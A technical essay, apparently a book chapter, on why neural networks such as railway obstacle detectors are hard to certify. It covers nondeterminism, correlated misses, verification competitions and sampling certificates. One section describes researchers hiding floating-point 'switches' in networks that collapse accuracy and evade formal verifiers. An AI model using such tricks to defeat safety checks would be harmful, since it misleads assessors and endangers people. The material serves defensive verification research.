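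The argument works better for software that returns to a known state after each task, as many reactor protection systems do. It can also work for a program that keeps a short history, such as one that detects a rapid rise in temperature, if engineers treat each complete series of readings as one input. The argument might apply to the train's speed computer if the computer restarted from a fixed state before every journey and recorded all its inputs.

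## Is randomness what makes learned systems hard to certify?

Engineers often say that AI is hard to certify because, unlike conventional software, it is not deterministic. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) concludes that large language models are non-deterministic and that traditional methods cannot validate them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, a security analyst complains that the same prompt often produces different outputs, which should not happen in a safety-critical application.

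Learned systems do involve randomness, but it explains little of why they are hard to certify. A network is still hard to certify after engineers remove nearly all of the randomness.

### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This sampling is the most visible source of variation in the output and the easiest to remove, because the operator can make the model always choose the most probable token.

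A language model's answers can vary even with sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a model, with sampling off, received the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

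The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", which the same model may continue with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another.

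The order changes between runs because a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same fix to SGLang, a program for running language models.

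Different chips also add numbers in different orders. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on that test and almost disappeared on the others. The maker of a train computer could also avoid the problem by approving the network on one fixed set of hardware.

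If many processor cores add to the same total, the result may also depend on which core finishes first. According to Thinking Machines Lab, language models normally don't use this kind of addition when generating answers, so it contributes nothing to the variation in the lab's experiment.

The last source is learning during operation. A network that kept adjusting its weights in service would soon differ from the one the assessor examined. Developers can prevent this by freezing the weights after training.

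### A frozen network on a train

The example train's obstacle detector has none of these problems if its makers take a little care. It does not sample, it runs on the train's own computer with no other users, and its weights are frozen. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that such a network is deterministic, so an image it gets wrong today will produce the same wrong answer whenever it recurs. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues note in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, that developers can implement a network either deterministically or with internal random variables.

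A trained network's timing can also be predictable. An ordinary image network does about the same number of multiplications for every image, whereas a conventional program's running time often depends on its input. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe a tool that translates trained networks into C code for aircraft computers. They extended it to spread the work over several cores on a fixed schedule, and analysed the longest time the code could take.

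Conventional software can be nondeterministic. Suppose the train's speed computer used two cores. One core stores a new speed restriction by writing the speed limit and then the location where it starts. The other reads both values to decide whether to brake. If it reads them between the two writes, it combines the new limit with the old location. Whether this happens depends on timing differences of less than a microsecond, so repeating the same journey could produce different outputs.

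A network's failures, like those of conventional software, occur at random because its inputs do. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong.

Determinism still lets investigators replay an accident. But a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so a correct answer on one image is useful only if it indicates how the network will treat similar ones. For conventional software, assessors use several other kinds of evidence to infer from tested inputs how the software will handle similar ones, but learned components lack that evidence. Chambers quotes a reply in which Ladkin said that nobody he knew working on the next edition of IEC 61508 saw any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements.

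### No complete specification of an obstacle

Testing and proof both compare a program with its specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, asks how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. Instead, the training examples serve as the specification. They are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image, so developers have to assume the network will handle images between the examples sensibly.

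Identifying every object on a railway correctly would not be enough, because a driver also has to decide whether an object poses a risk and needs a response. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge the risk of collision, argues that inaccurate identification may not be the most important problem. A track worker who has seen the train and stepped aside may need only the horn, while a child in the same place may be a reason to brake. If trains made an emergency stop in both cases, they could hardly run a service.

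Some learned components have a complete specification. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A large table already lists the correct advice for each combination of positions and speeds, and the networks are compressed copies of it. Engineers can check a network against every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a small lookup table that overrides it. For the system that gives horizontal turning advice, the networks alone matched 99.65% of the entries on average. This solution is convincing, but it requires the full table, and no such table exists for obstacles.

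For cameras, the best substitute for a written specification is probably human vision. Pai cites research that derives requirements from changes to an image, such as blur, that do not affect people's ability to recognise what is in it. If people can still see the obstacle, the network should detect it too. Testers can check this without defining "obstacle", although they still have to choose the images. Conventional specifications are often wrong, and Rushby traced essentially all failures of flight software to bad requirements. But a reviewer can read a written requirement and notice what it leaves out, which is much harder with a million images.

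### Requirements cannot be traced to weights

Tracing requirements to code reveals functions that were never implemented and code that nobody asked for. A neural network has no line of code for detecting people lying on the track, and whatever it has learned about them is spread over millions of weights that also affect everything else it recognises. According to the National Academies, nobody can look inside a large network to find its errors or the gaps in its training.

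Networks do acquire functions that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a network that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A reviewer would have deleted a line of code that did this, but with a network, testers have to suspect the shortcut and then look for it, for example by changing the backgrounds of test images.

Developers can trace requirements to data instead. For each requirement, they can list the situations it covers, the training images that show those situations, and the separate test images that check them. They would then see that the training set contained nobody lying down, so this method does the first job of traceability fairly well. It does the second job badly, because developers can learn little from even a complete set of images about which features the network used.

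### Full coverage with one image

Level A's coverage rules apply to code, and the code of a typical image network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, replaces negative totals with zero and repeats this for each layer. Processing a single image runs every statement, and because some totals are negative and others positive, it also produces both outcomes of the only important decision. One test can therefore achieve nearly full coverage, even if the network's weights are random and it cannot recognise anything.

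Testers could count patterns of units instead of lines of code, but a network with 1,000 units that can each be zero or positive has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹, so they could only sample them. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) recommends a coverage measure for networks, modelled on MC/DC, for finding images that the network gets wrong after a slight change. Using coverage to search for failures seems reasonable, but it is much harder to justify treating a high score as evidence that there are none.

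They also propose a more ambitious method. Mathematical analysis sorts the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, so that the network treats all the images in a class alike. Testers then draw random obstacle images from a database until every class has turned up. If they continue long enough without finding an obstacle outside the known classes, they can conclude that such obstacles are rare.

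The classes help testers organise the search, but they do not reduce the number of images needed to find something rare. To have a 95% chance of drawing a type of obstacle that appears in one image in a million, testers need about three million independent images, as the zero-failure formula also gives. The database also has to contain that type of obstacle.

### Neighbouring inputs can get different answers

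Testers of conventional code usually try a few values from each range and both sides of every boundary. If the speed computer brakes at 80 km/h where the limit is 30, they can be confident that it will also brake at 81, because the code simply compares the speed with the limit. They can't assume that a network will treat similar inputs alike. In an example from a National Academies report, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. On RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such changes, the best networks had not got much above 70% accuracy when that report appeared.

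These changes are partly a security problem, because ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce one and an attacker would usually have to design it. But Gleirscher and colleagues also worry about cases that need no attacker, such as a network detecting only one of two similar vehicles on a level crossing. Pai would treat sensitivity to unusual inputs as a sign that developers had described the operating conditions badly, which is how aviation guidance already treats it in conventional software. This rightly makes developers responsible, but it does not help a tester decide which inputs similar to one that passed are also safe. For small changes of a specified kind, a mathematical proof can sometimes answer that question.

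### The data leave out part of the world

Statistical testing requires test inputs that represent real use. The National Academies report that many projects train on images collected for other purposes, so nobody can say exactly what those images cover. It is also unclear what "cover" means, because every image is far from every other when compared by raw pixels.

Training makes the problem worse by minimising the average error. A network can lower this average by doing slightly better on common scenes and worse on rare ones, and on a railway the rare scenes are those with people on the track. Developers can add a second component to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but tests of that component are reliable only if the unfamiliar inputs they used resemble those it will meet in operation. The National Academies say that nobody can check this before deployment.

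One proposed remedy is to list the situations in which the machine must work and set an accuracy target for each. Developers then collect enough data to meet every target, and a separate team collects its own data for verification. This should stop good results on empty track from hiding poor results at level crossings in fog. It does not address situations missing from the list. Simulators for conventional software have the same weakness, but the speed computer has only a few inputs, each with a known meaning, so engineers can reason about combinations they never tested.

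The committee also expects developers to retrain the network whenever it encounters something new. Each retrained network is a different program, so its record of failure-free operation restarts from zero under the rule Littlewood recommends for corrected software.

### Two engineering cultures

The main finding of the National Academies report is that machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures. Safety engineers begin with the harm a machine could do and define the conditions in which it may operate. Machine-learning researchers generally look for methods that work across many environments, and define those environments only through their data. The two communities have little contact. The committee thinks machine-learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks, and that companies have already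 deployed systems in public without ensuring they are safe.

The report compares an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the image collection ImageNet, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ in critical systems. It considers this gap essentially impossible to bridge with statistical learning alone. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues similarly compare 99% accuracy with 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Both comparisons mix units, because they set a share of images against a failure rate. The gap may be real, but its size depends on how many images the machine sees of each object and whether the errors occur together.

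### From missed frames to a hazard rate

Suppose the train's network misses an obstacle in one frame out of 1,000. The camera records ten frames of each obstacle while there is still time to brake, and the train hits the obstacle only if the network misses it in all ten. An obstacle appears on the line once per 1,000 hours. As before, the hazard rate, or number of missed obstacles per hour, is the rate of obstacles multiplied by the probability of missing one.

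If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is (10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible. If they are fully correlated, the network detects an obstacle in either every frame or none. It then misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the hazard rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Most real networks will be somewhere in between:

| Share of missed frames that come from obstacles the network never sees | Obstacles missed | Hazard rate per hour |
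|---|---|---|
| None (independent misses) | 1 in 10³⁰ | 10⁻³³ |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| All (full correlation) | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

All four networks detect obstacles in 99.9% of frames, but developers who report only that figure leave out the information that matters most for safety.

Real misses tend to persist because a cause such as a person's dark clothing is still there a tenth of a second later. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a detector's internal signals to predict frames in which the detector will miss something, and its accuracy is only modestly lower when predicting 1.5 seconds ahead. If each miss were independent, nothing in the current frame could predict a later one. The evidence comes from one detector and one driving dataset, and the labels do not identify which object the detector missed, so it does not measure how long the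 detector keeps missing the same object.

If a detector's errors were random and independent from frame to frame, extra frames would quickly cancel them out. But a deterministic network that receives ten nearly identical images will often make the same mistake on all ten.

Software that combines frames can also prolong a miss or shorten it. In a car example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program keeps track of a stopped car ahead until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Even if the detector missed one frame in ten, the probability of 14 independent misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector failed to detect one stopped car in a million in any frame, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be 100 million times higher.

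### An aircraft warning system

Pai calculates in the opposite direction, from a safety target to what the network must achieve. The example is a system that uses a camera to find No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking out, and the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment had divided this limit among the system's parts, and the learned component's share was 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

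The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and reports the sign if it finds it in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If the images are independent and have the same chance of a miss, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ when the network misses the sign in 10% of images. The failure probability reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 12.4%. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10%, which many existing networks could probably achieve.

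If the misses were fully correlated, the same network would give no warning for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement, though not for verifying the result. That defence holds only if testers check the warnings as well as the images, because a network can meet the 10% requirement and still miss far too many signs.

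The difference affects how much data they need. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points. Testing the warning directly to 95% confidence would take about 15,000 different signs without a failure, and 12 images of the same sign would count as one test. The method assumes a working camera and no objects that look like the sign, and it does not yet deal with false alarms.

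### Adding more detectors

Gleirscher and colleagues calculate a hazard rate for driverless freight trains, with a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Their design has three modules, each containing a neural network and a conventional image-processing program, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. They assume that each of the six channels misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle, or a badly degraded image, occurs every 12 hours:

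- One module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them, which gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own inputs.)
- All three miss 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹ of them, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The second figure is almost 300 times better than the target, but only if the channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 100,000 were invisible to all six, the hazard rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the target.

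The proposed test for independence compares the pixels each channel relied on, so it could reveal that two channels work in the same way. But two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a grey object against grey ballast, and no test of practical size would detect a shared blind spot that affects one obstacle in 100,000. A network's blind spots are systematic, and according to the paper, the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults.

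### Language models in robots

Robots increasingly use models that make these problems harder. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a laboratory at Arizona State University first connected its robots to language models, then moved to vision-language models, which also interpret images. It now uses vision-language-action models, which also produce the robot's movements. Nvidia's Groot N1.6, a model for humanoid robots, uses a separate reasoning model to break complex instructions into steps. An engineering manager at Siemens EDA said most of the systems he had seen were still prototypes.

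A robot that accepts instructions in ordinary language has an even less complete specification than an obstacle detector. Ransalu Senanayake, the head of the Arizona laboratory, said his group had found more than 50 types of bias in such models and that these combine in far too many ways to list and test. The laboratory therefore trains another AI system to search for failures.

Timing is also harder to guarantee. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it acts. Yuan and colleagues found that, even without sampling, the length of one model's answers could vary by about 9,000 tokens depending on the hardware and batch size. Engineers can impose a maximum length, but then they need a safe action for when the model reaches the limit before it finishes.

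*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) measured timing errors in a system that recognises road works and advises on speed. The start of its advice was off by an average of 2.7 seconds (median 1.3 seconds). Its estimate of when the car entered the work zone was off by 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 130 metres. Even with a tolerance of one second either way, the system found only 43% of the transitions into and out of each stage, and only 19% of the transitions it reported were correct. Some of the error may come from the reference labels, because people disagree about where a work zone begins.

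## What can be proved about a neural network?

Testing the obstacle detector on one image does not show that it will get a slightly different image right. A mathematical proof can cover both images and every image in between. A trained network is a fixed sequence of simple calculations, so engineers can prove any true statement about it that they can express mathematically, just as RATP proved statements about its train control software. Each statement specifies a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. For example, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step in any colour value, and the condition might be that the network still reports a person.

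Testing cannot cover every image in a set like this. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 colour values. If each value can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰ possible images.

### A proof by hand

Take a tiny network that decides whether an object is close enough to the track for the train to brake. Its only input, x, is the object's distance in metres to the right of the track's centre line, with negative numbers for objects on the left. It has two neurons, *a* and *b*. Each replaces a negative value with zero and passes on a positive one, an operation called ReLU:

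*a* = max(0, x)

*b* = max(0, −x)

score = 1.5 − *a* − *b*

The train brakes if the score is above zero. The engineers want to prove that it brakes for every object within one metre of the centre line, so x runs from −1 to 1.

The simplest method calculates a lowest and highest value at each step. If x is between −1 and 1, so is −x, and therefore *a* and *b* are both between 0 and 1. This gives a minimum score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is below zero, so the proof fails even though nothing is wrong with the network. The −0.5 comes from setting *a* and *b* to 1 at the same time, which would require an object to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once.

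Splitting the problem into two cases removes this impossible combination:

| Case | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Every x falls into one of the two cases, and the score is at least 0.5 in both, which completes the proof. If the engineers wanted the train to brake for objects up to two metres away, the same method would give a lowest score of −0.5. This time the failure is real, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on the counterexample x = 2, which scores −0.5.

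Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, many neurons stay on one side of zero for the whole input set and need no split. Better bounds can also avoid splits. Over this range, *a* is never more than (x + 1)/2 and *b* is never more than (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because x cancels, so the score is at least 0.5 without any split. The best current tools use straight-line bounds like these and split cases only where the bounds are too loose, but they are still slow on some networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

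### The collision-avoidance networks

Much of the early work concerned ACAS Xu, a system that works out which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 GB, which are too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an alternative design replaces the tables with 45 small networks that total about 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its output is either a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

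Before 2017, specialised tools could handle networks of only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex could handle the ACAS Xu networks because it extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities to let values temporarily break the ReLU equations during the search, and split a neuron into cases only when repairing its equation did not work. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

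Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished. In the latest annual competition for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks violate about a quarter of the conditions.

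### What the 2026 tools can prove

The competition has grown from eight teams in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, to 13 tools in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results varied greatly from one kind of network to another:

| Network | Condition | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
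|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | Still finds the object after a small change to the image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers, under 80,000 parameters | Same label after a change of one brightness step per colour value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
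| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify | Same label after a change of one to eight steps | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with simplified weights | Same label after a small change | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network gave the winner no trouble and the transformers, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, defeated it on 77 questions out of 200. (The organisers chose the fourth group partly because the winner had struggled with those questions before.)

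The YOLO result is the most relevant to the train. The condition is that at least one of the detector's boxes must still identify the object with enough confidence. But the images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and a one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels. The changes are also small, and in the indoor test the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera on a moving train will shake.

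Each of these proofs also covers only one photograph and images very similar to it. Even 10,000 proofs that the detector recognises a person, each for a different test photograph, would prove nothing about a person who looks different from all of those. Proofs for a larger set of inputs would help, but someone has to define that set in numbers, and nobody can do that for "all images of a person on the track".

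One way around this is to generate the images with a second network. In another part of the competition, a generator is given five numbers, including the distance to a car ahead, and produces an image of the scene. The tools try to prove that a network given this image will estimate roughly the right distance for every scene in a given range. The best tools proved this for eight of 21 ranges and found counterexamples for 12. This is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, although it covers only scenes that the generator can produce.

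Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this seems to make it much less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5% of small photographs in ten categories correctly, and the winning tool could prove for 66% that the label was right and would stay the same after a change of two brightness steps. A network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps labelled only 57% correctly, with proofs for 35%, and neither network is accurate enough to control a train's brakes.

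### Mistakes in the verifiers

The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, even though a wrong answer lost 150 points and a correct one earned only 10. One tool did so 955 times because of a late bug, another 94 times, and the winner once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

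A wrong proof may go unnoticed because, unlike a counterexample, it can't be checked just by running the network. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the next best tool reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the people who set the questions had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably have earned full points. The judges also penalised ACT ten times elsewhere.

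The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check, as Rocq checks proofs about conventional code, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, an assessor has to trust the verification tool itself, which is a large and complicated program. Running two tools and comparing their answers is a sensible precaution, but the leading tools use similar methods and could make the same mistake.

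### From one decision to a whole flight

Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft move between decisions, so proofs about single pieces of advice do not rule out a collision. A closed-loop proof covers the network and the machine it controls together.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that ACAS Xu was safe. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to try. They then started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time to find which situations and advice could have led there. If no near-collision could be traced back to aircraft that were still out of the system's range, the rounded system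 would be safe.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the same near-collisions occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one near-collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back. Although such generous assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, they make a counterexample more convincing, because a system that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to be safe under worse ones.

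Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded version, and only at restricted speeds. One proof required the aircraft itself to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), faster than an airliner cruises. It covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and checked for collisions at one-second intervals. Another took about a minute but held only if the two aircraft flew at exactly 200 and 185 feet per second. Simulation would have been a poor substitute because it rarely found near-collisions. For encounters in which the aircraft's relative altitude changed, a batch of 1.5 million random simulations found an average of 0.07, so most batches found none.

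Other closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two notional collision-avoidance systems. The 2026 competition also included questions about Lyapunov functions, which assign a number to each state of a machine. If the number falls at every step from every state in a region, the machine must settle down, so a proof about one step covers all later steps. Two tools resolved all 80 questions about a simulated drone, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The network had only 275 parameters, and the drone's physics came from another small network trained to approximate it, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation holds.

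### Arithmetic on the deployed computer

Most verifiers prove statements about exact arithmetic, whereas the network runs on a computer that rounds. Each rounding error is tiny, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how an attacker could exploit it. Consider this sum:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of the exact answer, 1. Szász and colleagues built such sums into a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result as a hidden switch. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at once and 0.11% when it processed one on the same graphics chip, because the order of the additions changed. Every verifier they tested missed the precision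 switch and the hardest of the order-based switches.

The suggested remedy is to fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow exactly the same order, precision and rounding rules. Determinism therefore helps in proving things about the train's network, though it did little to make the network easier to test. The detector's makers would have to prove their claims about the program that runs on the train, not just the network it implements. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a few studies that do this by verifying the network as a program, usually in C.

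Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether rounding causes false certificates in networks that nobody has tampered with. The certificates came from a method that takes milliseconds per image and calculates a limit on how quickly a network's scores can change. If "person" leads every other label by 0.5, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of change in the image, then no change smaller than 0.25 can alter the answer. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths of a unit or less, far below the usual standard of 0.14 to 0.3. A search of the test images at that standard found none.

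Murray then altered the digit-recognition network by adding a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. The two changes cancel almost perfectly in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer they leave rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. For a similarly altered photograph classifier, 7.9% were false. Murray's improved method adds an allowance for rounding and rejects all the false certificates it was tested on, still within milliseconds. Rounding thus seems to be a minor problem for an honest manufacturer, but a serious one if the weights come from somebody else.

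### Certificates from sampling

Proof requires access to the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to share. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs only the network's outputs. A regulator sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper limit on the true failure probability. The network passes if this limit is below the regulator's figure.

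Separating the two steps is the best part of the proposal, because it makes someone state publicly how much risk is acceptable before the developer has any results. The calculation is harder to defend at very low failure rates. Levy and Perl use a target of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence as an example and say that a formula called Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size in advance, but they do not work it out. The formula limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To be sure that the gap is no more than 10⁻⁹, the developer needs:

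ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

At a million samples a second, this would take about 73,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it allows for averages anywhere between 0 and 1 and takes no advantage of the fact that failures are rare. The exact binomial calculation, which is the zero-failure rule for tests on demand, needs far fewer:

ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ samples, with no failures

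That would take 77 minutes at the same speed. A developer with a good simulator could do it, so the scheme's feasibility depends on the choice of formula.

An hourly failure limit also has to be converted if sampling gives a probability per image. Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system for cars, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At ten images a second, and if every image the network got wrong counted as a failure, the limit per image would be 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the developer would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ failure-free samples. The example contains no measured results.

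The tool, called RoMA, also relies on extrapolation. For each image, it makes many slightly altered copies and records how much confidence the network gives to the most likely wrong label. If these values follow a bell curve, the tool uses the curve to estimate how often the confidence would be high enough to cause a mistake. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A thousand copies will rarely include one beyond four, so there is too little data to confirm the curve's shape that far out. In one comparison with exact counts, the estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes but is 1.7 million times the 10⁻⁹ target.

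A more basic problem is that the tool starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures whether correct answers are stable. A detector that missed one person in ten in the original photographs could still get a perfect score, because the tool would test it only on the other nine.

Levy and Perl prefer sampling partly because they consider proof impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. The competition results show that this is no longer true in general, at least for proofs about small changes to an image. Their point about access to the weights is still valid.

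### Provable probabilistic safety

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, apply similar reasoning to whole machines, such as driverless cars and household robots. They argue that developers should stop trying to prove that such a machine is safe in every situation, because there are too many situations and the networks are too complex. Developers should instead prove that:

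average of f(s) over all situations s, weighted by how often each occurs < θ

Here f(s) is 1 if the machine fails in situation s and 0 otherwise, so the average is the failure probability. The threshold θ is the risk that society will accept. Developers would start by proving whatever threshold they can, then improve the machine and prove lower thresholds until the risk is acceptable.

They describe two ways to get such a proof. One uses an explicit model of the machine and its surroundings, for example a set of states that the machine will probably never leave. This tends to be too cautious, because the model has to allow for every uncertainty and so treats many harmless states as dangerous. The other samples situations and applies statistics, which avoids the explicit model but brings back the problem of rare failures. He and his colleagues want to combine the two.

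Calling this result "provable" overstates it. The mathematics can be flawless, but the result depends on the weights given to different inputs, which amount to an operational profile. If people in dark clothing appear half as often in the simulator as on the railway, the proof will understate their contribution to the risk by half.

The combination could still save a lot of testing. Suppose developers could show that the detector fails only in one difficult kind of situation, and that this kind makes up one in a million situations. To reach an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁹, they would then need a failure probability of only one in 1,000 in those situations, which takes about 4,600 failure-free tests to demonstrate instead of 4.6 billion. The hard part is showing that the detector never fails in any other situation. A network verifier might be able to show this for a small, well-defined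 set of inputs.

### Could a proof limit harm in the physical world?

Supporters of a research programme called guaranteed safe AI want powerful AI systems to come with a proof of safety, or at least a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. This takes three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. For the train, the world model would have to cover brakes, wet rails and the way people move near a track, and the specification might limit how often the train hits someone.

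Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, objects mainly to the world model. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to a real train only if the symbols describe the train accurately. Dickson accepts that engineers can calculate how likely a drone is to crash or a bridge to fail, but says the results are estimates, not guarantees. They usually come from records of past failures rather than from a model that predicted the failures.

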